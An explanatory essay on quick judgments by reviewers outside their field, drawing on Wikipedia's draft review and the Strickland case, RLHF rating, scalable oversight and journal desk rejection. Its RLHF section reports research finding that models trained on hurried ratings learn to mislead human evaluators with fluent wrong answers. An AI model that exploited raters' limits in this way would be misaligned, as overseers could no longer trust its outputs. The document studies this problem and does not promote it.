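# Quick Judgments by Reviewers Outside Their Field: Evidence from Wikipedia, Peer Review and AI Training

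## What is a fast triage judgment, and what does it mean to judge outside one's field?

A triage judgment is a quick first decision to accept an item, reject it, or send it on for fuller review. Wikipedia volunteers make such decisions about draft articles, journal editors make them about submitted papers, and paid raters make them about AI models' answers. In one typical case, a rater has three minutes to say whether a model has correctly answered a question about a passage of some 3,700 words (roughly 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process). The model has picked one of two possible answers and written an argument for its choice.

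Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave this task to 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students. The passage alone takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so a rater with three minutes has to skim, search for a keyword, or rely on the model's argument. A proxy cue is a feature that is easy to check and stands in for the quality that matters, such as fluent prose or press coverage of a draft biography's subject. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people approved flawed answers because the answers were assertive or long.

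The rater in this example is judging familiar material, since the passages are ordinary English prose. But many triage judgments are made by a general reviewer, meaning a competent judge without specialist knowledge of the item. A specialist has trained knowledge of the subject, language or culture the item belongs to. Both terms describe a person's relation to an item rather than a rank, so a cardiologist is a specialist on a question about heart drugs and a general reviewer on a question about contract law.

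### False acceptance and false rejection

A reviewer makes a false acceptance by approving an item that is wrong or bad, and a false rejection by turning away one that is right or good. In studies of AI raters, a false acceptance is usually called a "false positive", because approval counts as the positive result. In spam filtering and medical screening, the positive result is the alarm, so "false positive" corresponds to a false rejection.

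Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are bad, and a reviewer catches 80% of the bad items and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. The reviewer misses 20 bad items and rejects 90 good ones, making 110 errors in total.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good items | 810 | 90 (false rejections) | 900 |
| Bad items | 20 (false acceptances) | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

Of the 170 rejections, 80 are right and 90 are wrong. A reviewer who sounds fairly reliable is therefore mistaken in more than half of all rejections, simply because good items outnumber bad ones nine to one. If *b* is the share of bad items, *c* the share of bad items the reviewer catches and *f* the share of good items the reviewer wrongly rejects, then the share of rejections that are right is

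*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With the numbers above, this comes to 0.08 / 0.17, or about 47%. If half the items were bad, the same reviewer would be right in 89% of rejections. If only one item in a hundred were bad, it would be about 7%. How far to trust a rejection therefore depends as much on the share of bad items as on the reviewer's skill.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here too. This reviewer decides 890 of the 1,000 cases correctly, while someone who accepted everything unread would get 900 right but let all 100 bad items through. Which reviewer is better depends on how much harm a false acceptance does compared with a false rejection.

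If the reviewer passes the 170 doubtful items to a specialist instead of rejecting them, the specialist can accept the 90 good ones after reading only 170 items, not all 1,000. The 20 false acceptances remain, because nobody looks at them again.

### Shortage of time, of technical knowledge, and of a language or culture

Quick judgments by outsiders tend to be short of several things at once, and it is easy to blame the wrong one.

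Lack of time alone can cause readers to judge wrongly. The passages in the three-minute task come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of reading questions built partly by testing people under a time limit. Each timed reader saw a question and four possible answers, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the passage and five more seconds to choose. On half of the 6,737 questions, most of the five timed readers chose wrongly. On a sample of 367 questions, the majority vote of three readers without a time limit was right 93.5% of the time, and 89.1% of the time on the questions that most timed readers had got wrong. Pang and colleagues recruited both groups from the same crowdwork platform, so they varied the time and not the specialist knowledge.

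Their design exaggerates the gap somewhat, because question writers earned bonuses for questions that skimmers got wrong, and the published set includes only questions on which careful readers mostly agreed. Still, the result is hard to explain except by time, because people of similar ability failed in 45 seconds at something they could do well in an hour.

Extra time does not necessarily make up for a lack of technical knowledge. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that the rules had changed for people who rate the answers of Google's Gemini models. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google had told the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic that its contractors should no longer skip prompts outside their expertise. The earlier guidelines had told them to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for instance in coding or mathematics.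 Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gives the example of a contractor with no scientific background who gets a niche cardiology question. With ten more minutes, that contractor could read the answer more carefully, but would still not notice a wrong dose without knowing the right one. The old rule allowed deferral, which means passing a case on instead of deciding it. Neither article reports how often contractors misjudged such answers after the change, so the episode shows that raters are asked to judge answers without the knowledge they need, but not how much damage this does.

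In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction. They class mistakes that come from limited time, attention or care as "tractable", because better methods of collecting judgments could reduce them. They class people's poor judgment of difficult tasks as "fundamental", because it can persist even with full information and extended time. As evidence, they cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having no time limit. This shows that unlimited time is not always enough, but not that specialists would have done better, since a tired or careless reader can miss an error that needs no special knowledge to spot.

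A judge may also have the time and technical knowledge but not know the language or culture. For example, an English-speaking cardiologist reading a machine translation of a Tamil leaflet about heart medicine can check the doses, but probably cannot tell whether an elderly patient would find the original wording confusing or rude.

Raters from different cultures can also read the same instructions differently. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", a word that raters of AI answers often have to apply. One rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive. Survey researchers have long found that the same question can measure different things in different cultural groups. Asking each rater twice does not reveal the problem, because a rater who reads "helpful" in an unexpected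 way will read it that way again, and the answers will look reliable.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A longer time limit or a smaller pile may solve a shortage of time, but it helps much less when a rater doesn't know the subject or the language. Such a rater can use the extra time to look things up, but a beginner may not know what to look up or which source to believe. The distinctions also matter when interpreting research. Wen and colleagues compared a model's answers before and after a particular kind of training. They didn't vary the raters' time or knowledge, and they list the lack of raters with differing abilities among the study's limitations. Their results apply directly to competent readers in a hurry, but applying them to a layperson judging cardiology requires further argument.

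### How ratings become training: RLHF

When the item is an AI model's answer, a triage judgment can do more than settle one case. Developers use such judgments to shape the model itself, through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Casper and colleagues describe three steps:

1. People compare or rate outputs of the model. Often they see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
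2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. It can then score any number of new outputs without a person present.
3. Developers adjust the original model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model, usually with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from where it started.

Training uses a reward model because human raters are expensive and slow. But the reward model learns what raters approved, which may not be what was correct. Wen and colleagues distinguish three easily confused quantities: whether an output is correct, whether a human judges it correct, and what score the reward model gives it. Training directly raises that score. Human approval tends to rise too if the reward model imitates the raters well, but correctness rises only as far as the raters could recognise it. Specialists with no time limit could in principle provide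 the verdicts used for training, but Wen and colleagues consider this too expensive at the scale required.

A small calculation shows how an error travels. In the usual method for paired comparisons, the reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

Suppose 70% of hurried raters prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one. The best-fitting scores then put the wrong answer ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. In the third step, that lead makes fluent wrong answers more likely.

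Hiring more raters with the same shortage of time or knowledge does not help. Ten thousand would still split about 70 to 30, and the reward model would only fit the mistake more precisely. Purely random inconsistency is common but less worrying, because it tends to average out. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, Ghafouri and colleagues found that scores differed by 15 points or more in about a fifth of pairs of closely similar prompts. That comparison did not vary the raters' time or knowledge.

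### Scalable oversight

If the ratings are only as good as the raters, the whole method has a problem when a model becomes more capable than its raters. Scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge well unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites two definitions with different emphases. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues wrote of making effective use of limited human oversight, where the main constraint is time. Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022 of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, so the problem is that the supervisors lack knowledge.

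Studies of the second version deliberately use judges who know less than the system they judge, because that is the situation researchers need to prepare for. A judge who knew as much as the system could check the answer directly. The researchers give non-experts questions that they struggle to grade alone, add some form of help, and see whether the verdicts improve.

One form of help is to break the task up. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a version in which people check subtasks that are easier to evaluate, and a procedure combines their verdicts into one on the whole task. This works only if the subtasks really are easier to judge and no errors go unnoticed in how they fit together. Another form is debate, in which AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments instead of the underlying task. In a third, recursive reward modelling,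 trained evaluators do part of the judging, supervised by further evaluators and ultimately by people.

According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, it is unclear whether such proposals work for research tasks that are hard to supervise. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using these protocols in production.

### Why the matter presses in late 2026

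Reviewers have always had too much to read, but AI models have made it easier to produce work that needs an expert to judge it. Human supervision now visibly fails in the two ways that *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) identifies: an AI agent acts faster than a person can review its work, or it works outside the reviewer's expertise.

Software review is one example of the shortage of time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, most of it written by its Claude models. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but someone still has to review the code or decide to skip the review. Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand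 lines fell to 46% of their earlier rate on changes with no detected AI use, and to 36% on changes with it. Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code. If a reviewer wrote the same number of comments over that much more code, the rate would fall to about 35%. The figures are therefore consistent with reviewers doing as much work as before but spreading it over more code, though code that needs fewer comments would also lower the rate.

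In mathematics, even specialists can lack the knowledge to judge new work. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that a day after the release, almost no human had understood any of the proofs. One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards such a proof for years, but found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

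DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object that people have limited attention, and that so many results will inevitably leave them unable to sort the good from the worthless. For correctness, this objection is weaker than it sounds, because 42% of the results came with a complete certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. People don't have to check those proofs line by line, but they still have to confirm that the formal statement is the problem mathematicians meant, and work out which of the new ideas are worth learning. Both tasks require readers who know the field and have the time.

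## What do Wikipedia's reviewers go by when they do not know the subject?

A new article on the English-language Wikipedia reaches a volunteer reviewer in one of two ways. Established editors can publish straight away, and reviewers check the page afterwards in a process called new pages patrol. Newcomers usually submit a draft to Articles for Creation, where a reviewer decides whether to publish it. Both queues cover subjects as varied as footballers, beetles, software firms and physicists, so most of the articles a volunteer sees are outside their field.

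### Two queues and the people who work through them

According to the guide to Wikipedia's new pages patrol, reviewers check every new article and every redirect (a page that forwards readers to another title), except those by authors with "autopatrolled" permission. They look first for serious problems such as attack pages, copyright violations and vandalism. A page can pass without being good, as long as it is not entirely unsuitable.

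Wikipedia had 821 new page reviewers, plus 862 administrators with the same permission, according to a version of its page curation page from April 2024 or earlier. By North8000's rough estimate in *New pages patrol/Practical tips*, about 450 new articles a day needed a human reviewer in 2024, and the 30 most active reviewers handled about 80% of them, or about 12 a day each. The next 70 handled little more than one a day each.

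Articles for Creation works like this:

1. The author adds a submission template to the draft, which puts it in the queue.
2. A reviewer follows a flowchart: does the article already exist, is the topic encyclopedic, is it notable (Wikipedia's word for meriting an article), and are the sources reliable? A biography of a living person also needs citations attached to particular statements.
3. The reviewer accepts the draft, declines it or rejects it. A declined draft goes back to the author, who can fix it and resubmit. A rejected one can't come back.
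4. If nobody edits a draft for six months, administrators delete it.

Wikipedia's reviewers need experience of Wikipedia, but they don't have to know any particular subject. ProgrammingGeek (2018), in *WikiProject Articles for Creation*, explains that almost any established account may review drafts by hand. To use the script that speeds up the work, a reviewer needs a longer editing record and an administrator's permission. Administrators also check the editing history of people who apply to patrol new pages.

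The queue's length varies widely. In October 2018 it held about 4,000 drafts, and authors waited more than two months. It held over 4,000 again in July 2021, when volunteers emptied it within a month, as they recorded in *WikiProject Articles for creation/July 2021 Backlog Drive* (2021). In 2022 a reviewer asked the trustees of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, what it was doing to protect both processes from "system overload", according to The Signpost (2022), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper. After another drive, the queue fell below 500 drafts in early June 2025, then began to grow again.

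Most drafts never become articles. A Foundation employee, Samwalton9-WMF (2025), in *How has the reviewer workload … changed over time?*, counted between 10,408 and 13,088 approvals a year from 2020 to 2024, against 105,000 to 132,000 deleted drafts. Approvals made up 8% to 11% of the two combined. That share understates a serious author's chances, because many of the deleted drafts were abandoned, some before anyone submitted them. In late 2023, reviewers accepted about 16% of the drafts they decided on.

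### The Strickland draft

Donna Strickland is a Canadian physicist who helped invent chirped pulse amplification, a technique for producing very short, powerful laser pulses. On March 28, 2018, a new Wikipedia user submitted a short draft biography of her, which a reviewer declined on May 23. On October 2 she won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics, and within 90 minutes someone had published a new article about her.

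The reviewer's own account is by Bradv, in *Strickland incident* (2018). Bradv began with what the draft claimed: that Strickland was an associate professor at the University of Waterloo, had co-invented the laser technique, was a fellow of The Optical Society and had won three other awards. From this he concluded that the subject was "potentially notable". He then turned to the draft's three sources:

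- a 1985 research paper by Strickland and Gérard Mourou, who later shared the prize
- a biography on the website of The Optical Society, of which Strickland was a past president
- a staff profile at the University of Waterloo

Bradv judged that none of the three references was independent. Strickland had written the first, the second came from a society she had led, and the third came from her employer. He declined the draft with a standard message about its references and an invitation to ask for help. The draft's author never edited Wikipedia again, and nobody else touched the draft for over four months. It would have been due for deletion in late November if that had continued.

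The decline was meant as a request for better sources. Bradv says that new editors often look for the sources that seem most authoritative to them, such as an official biography, and are confused when a reviewer wants news articles instead. Most can sort this out after a conversation, but in this case there was none, so the provisional decline became final.

### Press coverage as a proxy for importance

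Bradv asked whether the draft cited anyone independent who had written about Strickland. This was a proxy cue for whether chirped pulse amplification mattered, which a laser physicist would probably have asked instead. Using the cue is sensible because a volunteer who doesn't know optics can answer the question in a minute or two, other volunteers can check the answer, and it keeps out the many people who cite their own websites as proof of their importance.

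Wikipedia has a separate guideline for academics because press coverage is a poor measure of their notability. An academic can qualify by being a fellow of a major scholarly society that reserves the title as a highly selective honour. The draft's claim about The Optical Society could therefore have been enough, if Strickland was in fact a fellow and the fellowship was that selective.

The reviewer got stuck on both points. The society's own website confirmed the fellowship, but Bradv read the rules as requiring at least one further source. On selectivity, the guideline didn't mention the society, and Wikipedia's article about it relied on material the society had published itself. A specialist in optics would have known the answer, but Bradv had to judge the society, and through it the physicist, by the state of the society's Wikipedia article.

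Requiring independent sources is a good test when an article's subject has a reason to exaggerate and reporters have a reason to look into it. The test works tolerably for companies and musicians but badly for academics, who gain their standing when other researchers use their work, which rarely makes the news. Even when a newspaper reports a fellowship, it most likely got the fact from the society that awarded it, so the report adds little to the official source.

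*Wikipedia's Strickland affair* (GreenMeansGo, Pössel and Troutman, 2018) presents three Wikipedia editors' separate views of the case. Markus Pössel proposed accepting an institution's word on plain yes-or-no facts, such as who holds a named chair or has won a prize. Universities know who their professors are and have nothing to gain by lying about it. He would not accept an institution's word that its own prize is prestigious. This seems right, but it solves only part of Bradv's problem. A reviewer would still need to find out whether a fellowship of The Optical Society was a real distinction, which takes knowledge of the field.

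### Would a short search have settled it?

Bradv's defence rests partly on Wikipedia's rules. Since 2005, when a false biography of the journalist John Seigenthaler caused a scandal, Wikipedia has required strict sourcing for articles about living people. Editors who want to delete an existing article must look for better sources, but reviewers assess a draft as it stands and have no such duty. With 4,000 drafts waiting, a five-minute search for each would also have taken volunteers about 330 hours in total.

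He also points out that Strickland was one of many laureates without an article. By another editor's count, more than a third of all laureates since 2001 had none when the prize was announced. GreenMeansGo cites a lower figure from Ian Ramjohn of Wiki Education, a non-profit that teaches people to edit Wikipedia. Ramjohn found that 12 of the 91 laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine since 2007 had no article beforehand. The two counts are compatible, since the first includes the other prizes and the years when Wikipedia was new and small. The second is the better comparison for a physicist in 2018, and it shows that 87% of those laureates already had an article.

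The critics' best evidence is Strickland's citation record. In the discussion below the three editors' piece, the commenter Xxanthippe noted that more than 8,000 scientific papers had cited her work before the prize, which anyone could have found on Google Scholar. Under the academic guideline, heavy citation is by itself a ground for inclusion. Chris Troutman, who thought the draft was rightly declined, replied that the guideline doesn't set a number of citations that is enough. David Eppstein answered that nearly all of Wikipedia's criteria are subjective, that editors had settled in practice what this one meant through past deletion debates, and that the draft easily met that standard.

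Eppstein's argument is stronger, because reviewers are supposed to accept a draft that would probably survive a deletion debate. Still, a passing volunteer can look up a citation count in a minute but may lack the experience to know that it is high for laser physics, or how earlier debates about academics went. Another commenter, Ymblanter, who is a physicist in a related field, thought that specialised review articles crediting Strickland with the technique must exist, but that it would take an expert in ultrafast optics to find them.

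So the case involved a shortage of both time and knowledge. Bradv wrote that he wished he had taken "a few extra minutes" to search for sources and publish the draft. He already thought the subject might qualify, so he could probably have found enough sources in that time. A reviewer who didn't recognise the fellowship as a promising sign would have had less reason to look.

The route into Wikipedia mattered too, because a weak page that is already published stays until somebody makes a case against it, while a weak draft has to be improved before it gets in. Bradv thought that if the author had published the Strickland page directly, it would have survived as a poorly sourced biography. Pössel found that early versions of some male laureates' articles, written long before their prizes, were in worse shape than the Strickland draft.

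### Which way the errors go

No one seems to have had specialists re-judge a random sample to measure how often reviewers wrongly decline drafts. The available estimates come from reviewers' own impressions. In the same discussion, DGG, a very experienced reviewer, put the error rate of the best reviewers at 1% to 2% and guessed that at least three quarters of the errors at Articles for Creation were wrong declines. He blamed fast or tired reviewing, and the scepticism that develops after reading many hopeless submissions.

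If his higher figure is right, even the best reviewers get 20 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, with 15 false rejections and 5 false acceptances. If they accept 160 of the 1,000 drafts, as in late 2023, 155 of those are good. With the 15 they wrongly rejected, there were 170 good drafts, so they turned away about 9% of them. That is more than four times the overall error rate of 2%, which is low mostly because bad drafts are easy to decline.

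Reviewers also have an incentive to decline drafts. Barkeep49, another commenter, observed that reviewers were much more likely to get into trouble for accepting a draft than for declining one. A third, Galobtter, explained that patrollers and other editors look at what a reviewer accepts, while complaints about declines end up on obscure discussion pages, often from authors who have given up by the time anyone answers. Galobtter guessed that wrong declines made up 80% or more of the errors on academics and a much smaller share on companies, where the demand for independent sources makes more sense. These guesses fit what one would expect from the two kinds of rule.

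Samwalton9-WMF found that the acceptance rate rose from about 16% to about 31% during an organised drive in November 2023. Reviewers told him that drives make people keener to tackle long or complicated drafts, so good ones waiting in the queue get read. If so, the drafts that need the most thought ordinarily wait longest. Alternatively, reviewers may become more lenient when they rush through a backlog. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody controlled which drafts reviewers picked, how long they spent or what they knew.

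### Deletion without discussion

The quickest decision on a published article is speedy deletion, in which an administrator removes the page without a debate. *Participation in Wikipedia's Article Deletion Processes* (Geiger and Ford, 2011) covers every article deleted from June 2007 to July 2011, about 2.24 million. Administrators removed 59.66% of them by speedy deletion.

The most common reason by far for speedy deletion on Wikipedia was "no indication of importance", which accounted for 37.13% of cases, or nearly 500,000 pages.

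| Reason for speedy deletion, 2007–2011 | Pages | Share of speedy deletions |
|---|---|---|
| No indication of importance | 497,397 | 37.13% |
| Unambiguous advertising | 101,723 | 7.59% |
| Patent nonsense | 88,084 | 6.58% |
| No context | 79,139 | 5.91% |
| Pure vandalism | 68,454 | 5.11% |

An administrator who gives the most common reason is saying that the text does not show why the subject is important, which can be true even when the subject is important. This is another thing administrators can check without knowing the field. The requirement also puts newcomers at a disadvantage, since they may not realise that an article has to state its subject's importance.

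Geiger and Ford conclude that most speedily deleted articles could be considered encyclopedic but did not fit the project's standards. This goes further than their data, because the records contain the administrator's reason for each deletion but no measure of the subject's quality. A page about somebody's school band would get the same code as a page about a neglected chemist. Nobody reread the deleted pages to see how many were of each kind, so although the count shows how much depends on the cue, we don't know how often the cue misleads.

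Editors can also nominate an article for a public discussion, which usually lasts seven days. This gives more time and lets several people contribute, but those people are rarely newcomers. On average 95.8% of participants had taken part in such a discussion before, and only 17.59% of the creators of nominated articles joined the discussion of their own article. The creator is often the one person who knows the subject and where to find sources. Some of the absent creators were surely promoters with nothing useful to add, and others may never have seen the notice. Either way, the debate often went ahead without whatever they knew. (Appeals after a deletion exist as well, but they depend on the same people coming back.)

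These figures are old. Since 2018, brand-new accounts have had to start articles as drafts, so some pages that administrators used to delete on sight now go to the Articles for Creation queue.

### Gender and race

Many newspapers treated the Strickland case as an example of bias against women. The case alone is poor evidence of that, because 12 recent science laureates had lacked an article and reviewers often apply the academic guideline too strictly to men as well. But an even-handed reviewer can still produce a biased result. If the press writes less about women scientists than about equally good men, a rule based on press coverage will keep more of the women out. Katherine Maher, then head of the Wikimedia Foundation, told journalists that Wikipedia was "a mirror of the world's biases, not the source of them". This is a fair answer to the charge of misogyny, but she was also conceding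 that the proxy passes on other people's bias.

*Ms. Categorized* (Tripodi, 2021) used interviews, observation and deletion records, and found that editors nominated biographies of women for deletion as non-notable more often than biographies of men, even when the women met Wikipedia's criteria.

The age of the articles complicates comparisons of this kind. According to figures that GreenMeansGo quotes, women were the subjects of 17.82% of English-language biographies in late 2018, and volunteers had been adding about 72 new biographies of women a day for three and a half years. Women's biographies were therefore newer on average, and new pages get the most scrutiny. If women made up 30% of new biographies, and editors nominated only new ones without regard to gender, 30% of nominations would concern women. That would exceed women's 17.82% share of all biographies even though the editors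 showed no bias. The finding may still be right, but a raw gap in nomination rates overstates whatever bias there is. A fair test has to compare men's and women's biographies of the same age.

Fewer studies have examined race. Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi (2023), in *"Too Soon" to Count?*, looked at academics whose pages editors had nominated for deletion. A larger online presence predicted that a white man's page would survive, but it predicted the outcome much less consistently for women and people of colour. Editors were also more likely to call a woman's page "too soon". They tended to mean that she was early in her career, although in Wikipedia's guidance the phrase refers to a lack of coverage.

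This suggests that reviewers apply even the proxy unevenly. But the evidence is observational and comes from pages that somebody had already picked out for deletion, and the groups of academics may have differed in field and seniority. Neither study varied how much time the editors had or how much they knew, so we can't tell from these studies whether specialists would have judged more evenly.

### Sorting drafts by topic

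If the problem is that reviewers don't know the subject, an obvious remedy is to show drafts to people who do. Bradv suggested sorting drafts by topic to attract experts. In the same month, a Wikimedia Foundation employee argued that a quantum physicist who edits Wikipedia would have recognised the importance of Strickland's society.

Asthana and Halfaker (2018), in *With Few Eyes, All Hoaxes are Deep*, found a way to automate the sorting. They contrasted reviewing new pages with fighting vandalism, which Wikipedia does efficiently because almost anyone can recognise a vandalised sentence. Judging a new article takes more time and often some knowledge of its subject, yet all reviewers worked from a single queue.

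Asthana and Halfaker trained their classifier on labels that volunteers had already made. Groups of editors interested in a subject, called WikiProjects, tag the articles they look after, so an article on lasers may carry the tag of WikiProject Physics. There are too many WikiProjects to use each as a category, so Asthana and Halfaker used Wikipedia's directory of projects to group them into a smaller set of broad topics. They then turned the words of each article into numbers with word2vec, a method that gives similar values to words used in similar contexts, so "laser" is closer to "photon" than to "midfielder". The model learned to predict an article's topics from these numbers, and an article could have several.

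Averaged over topics, the model had a ROC-AUC of 95.2%. This is the probability that the model scores a random article on a topic higher than a random article on something else, so guessing would get 50%. On a stricter measure, which penalises false alarms more when a topic is rare, the model scored 74.5%.

Suppose 40 of 4,000 waiting drafts are about physics, and the model catches 36 of them while wrongly labelling 5% of the rest as physics. A physicist then has 234 drafts to look through instead of 4,000, though only 36 of them are about physics. Labelling a draft's subject is also much easier for the model than judging whether the draft deserves an article. The Strickland draft would have been easy to label because it was full of optics and laser pulses.

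Wikipedia did adopt sorting in some form, and by July 2021 the Articles for creation project's pages linked to a sorted list of submissions and a list of participants by subject. It is unclear whether this reduced wrong declines. The yearly share of drafts approved stayed between 8% and 11% from 2020 to 2024, but that share depends mostly on what people submit, so it would hardly show an improvement in how reviewers handled a few hundred academics. Reviewers can also ignore the sorted list, so a physics draft may be no more likely to reach a physicist than before.

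### Drafts written by AI

Wikipedia's reviewers have always gone by the writing as well as the sources. Sage Ross of Wiki Education, speaking at an event described in Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), said that editors traditionally judged contributors by whether their writing was coherent and showed familiarity with the subject. This helped reviewers who didn't know the subject, because a person who could write a sensible page about beetles had usually read something about them. It is a weaker cue now that a chatbot can write the page for someone who hasn't.

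*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) reports that two detectors flagged more than 5% of newly created English articles as AI-generated, at settings that wrongly flagged 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5.

The effect is harder to see at Articles for Creation. Samwalton9-WMF found that monthly submissions in 2025 were about 23% above the earlier average, while the number of different drafts rose by only about 13%, so authors were resubmitting each draft more often. Reviewers had about 25% more reviews to do. The acceptance rate barely changed, although he had expected a wave of poor AI-written drafts to lower it.

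This is less reassuring than it seems, because his count left out drafts that administrators deleted without a formal review, as often happens to the most blatantly AI-written ones. The acceptance rate would also stay steady if reviewers were accepting AI-written drafts that only looked sound.

That second possibility is realistic. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) describes how the organization ran 3,078 new articles from its own courses through Pangram, an AI detector, which flagged 178. About half the staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles. They expected invented references but found them in only 7% of the articles. In more than two thirds, a plausible sentence cited a real and relevant source that didn't contain the claim. Most of the edits that staff reverted had seemed acceptable on a cursory review. Staff proposed some of the worst articles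 for deletion, but other editors removed several of the proposals.

Staff checked only the flagged articles, so there is no equivalent figure for articles that students wrote themselves, some of which would surely fail as well. The faults in the flagged articles were invisible to a quick reader. These articles had the right kind of sources and got through despite their unsupported claims, while a reviewer turned away the Strickland draft, which had true claims but the wrong kind of sources.

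Quick readers were poor at spotting hoaxes before chatbots, too. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) asked people to tell hoax articles on Wikipedia from real ones. They did badly, and an automated classifier did much better. The researchers had studied features such as an article's structure, its connections to the rest of Wikipedia and its creator's record. So when readers don't know the subject, indirect cues can be a better guide than their own reading of the text. This works only if the cues are hard to fake, which is less true of fluent prose than it used to be.

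Wikipedia's editors responded in August 2025 by allowing speedy deletion of articles that were obviously AI-generated with minimal human input, as The Wikipedian's *The Top Ten Wikipedia Stories of 2025* (2025) recounts. They also adopted a guideline against generating new articles from scratch with language models, which *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* quotes. In March 2026 they banned adding chatbot text to articles, except for translation and light copyediting.

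The speedy-deletion rule suits general reviewers because obvious traces of a chatbot are easy to spot, but it is less useful against text without them. A high score from an AI detector isn't enough for speedy deletion, according to the Taiwanese news report *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026). People sometimes write in a style that detectors flag as AI, and rewording can hide machine-written text. Volunteers are supposed to treat the score as a reason to check the citations and the author's other edits.

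Checking sources can also require knowledge. 林 describes a passage in the article on *Estola albosignata*, a species of beetle, that cited real sources in German and French. The sources were off topic, and the French one was about a different creature. To notice this, a volunteer had to find the sources and read or translate them.

Wiki Education now puts some of that work back on the author. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) explains that when the AI detector Pangram flags text in a live article, staff remove that text and ask the author to quote the passage that supports each claim. If the author can do so, the text may return. A general reviewer can compare a sentence with a quoted passage far more easily than judge an article on an unfamiliar beetle. But staff ask for quotes only when Pangram flags the text, and Wiki Education says it has no good way of telling how much AI-written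 text Pangram misses.

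## How much good work does a journal's first screening turn away?

Wikipedia's reviewers mostly decide without help from specialists. Academic journals can send a paper to outside reviewers who work on the same subject, but editors at leading journals turn down most papers without doing so. Editors call this desk rejection. The editor who decides often knows the broad field but not the paper's topic.

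### What editors look for

Lee, Boyd and Bero, in *A look inside the black box*, describe how they interviewed editors at three leading biomedical journals and watched them work. One or two editors rejected 50% to 80% of submissions outright, for one or more of these reasons:

- the topic lacked novelty
- the topic did not suit the journal's readers
- the methods were weak
- the findings were unlikely to change clinical practice

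Editors are well placed to judge some of these. Few people know a journal's readers better, and editors can usually recognize a missing control group even outside their own specialty. Novelty is harder to judge, because an editor who hasn't followed a topic may not know what earlier papers have shown. The editors came from a wide range of medical disciplines and had 2 to 36 years of experience, but a small team can't cover all of medicine.

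Theodora Bloom, executive editor of *The BMJ*, argued in *Peer review and gatekeeping* (2014) that only specialists can assess whether researchers did the work properly, while editors routinely choose what will interest their readers. In practice, editors also rejected papers for weak methods before any outside specialist had seen them.

Desk rejection is quick by the standards of academic publishing. *Tenure Under Pressure* (2025) cites a median of about nine days, based on authors' reports to the website SciRev. This figure measures how long authors wait, and a paper may spend most of that time in a queue rather than being read by an editor.

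### The 14 most cited papers

Journals seldom let researchers see rejected manuscripts, so there is little evidence on how many good ones they turn away. In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) studied 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. They traced which rejected manuscripts later appeared in other journals and counted the citations each published article received.

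The three journals rejected 946 of the manuscripts and accepted 62, according to *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014), a news report that reprints the study's abstract. Other journals later published 757 of the rejected ones. The report and Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance* (2014) both give 722 desk rejections. A figure of 772 also circulates, but 722 (72% of the 1,008 manuscripts) fits better than 772 (77%) with an earlier study that probably drew on the same collection. *Predictors of publication* (Lee, Boyd and colleagues, 2006) followed 1,107 submissions to the same journals in 2003 and 2004, of which editors rejected 70% outright.

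On average, the editors chose well. Accepted papers received more citations than rejected ones, and papers rejected after outside review received more than those rejected at the desk. Papers with lower reviewer scores also received fewer citations.

The editors did badly with the papers that went on to be cited most. Of the 808 articles in the data that were eventually published, the three journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited, 12 of them without sending them out for peer review.

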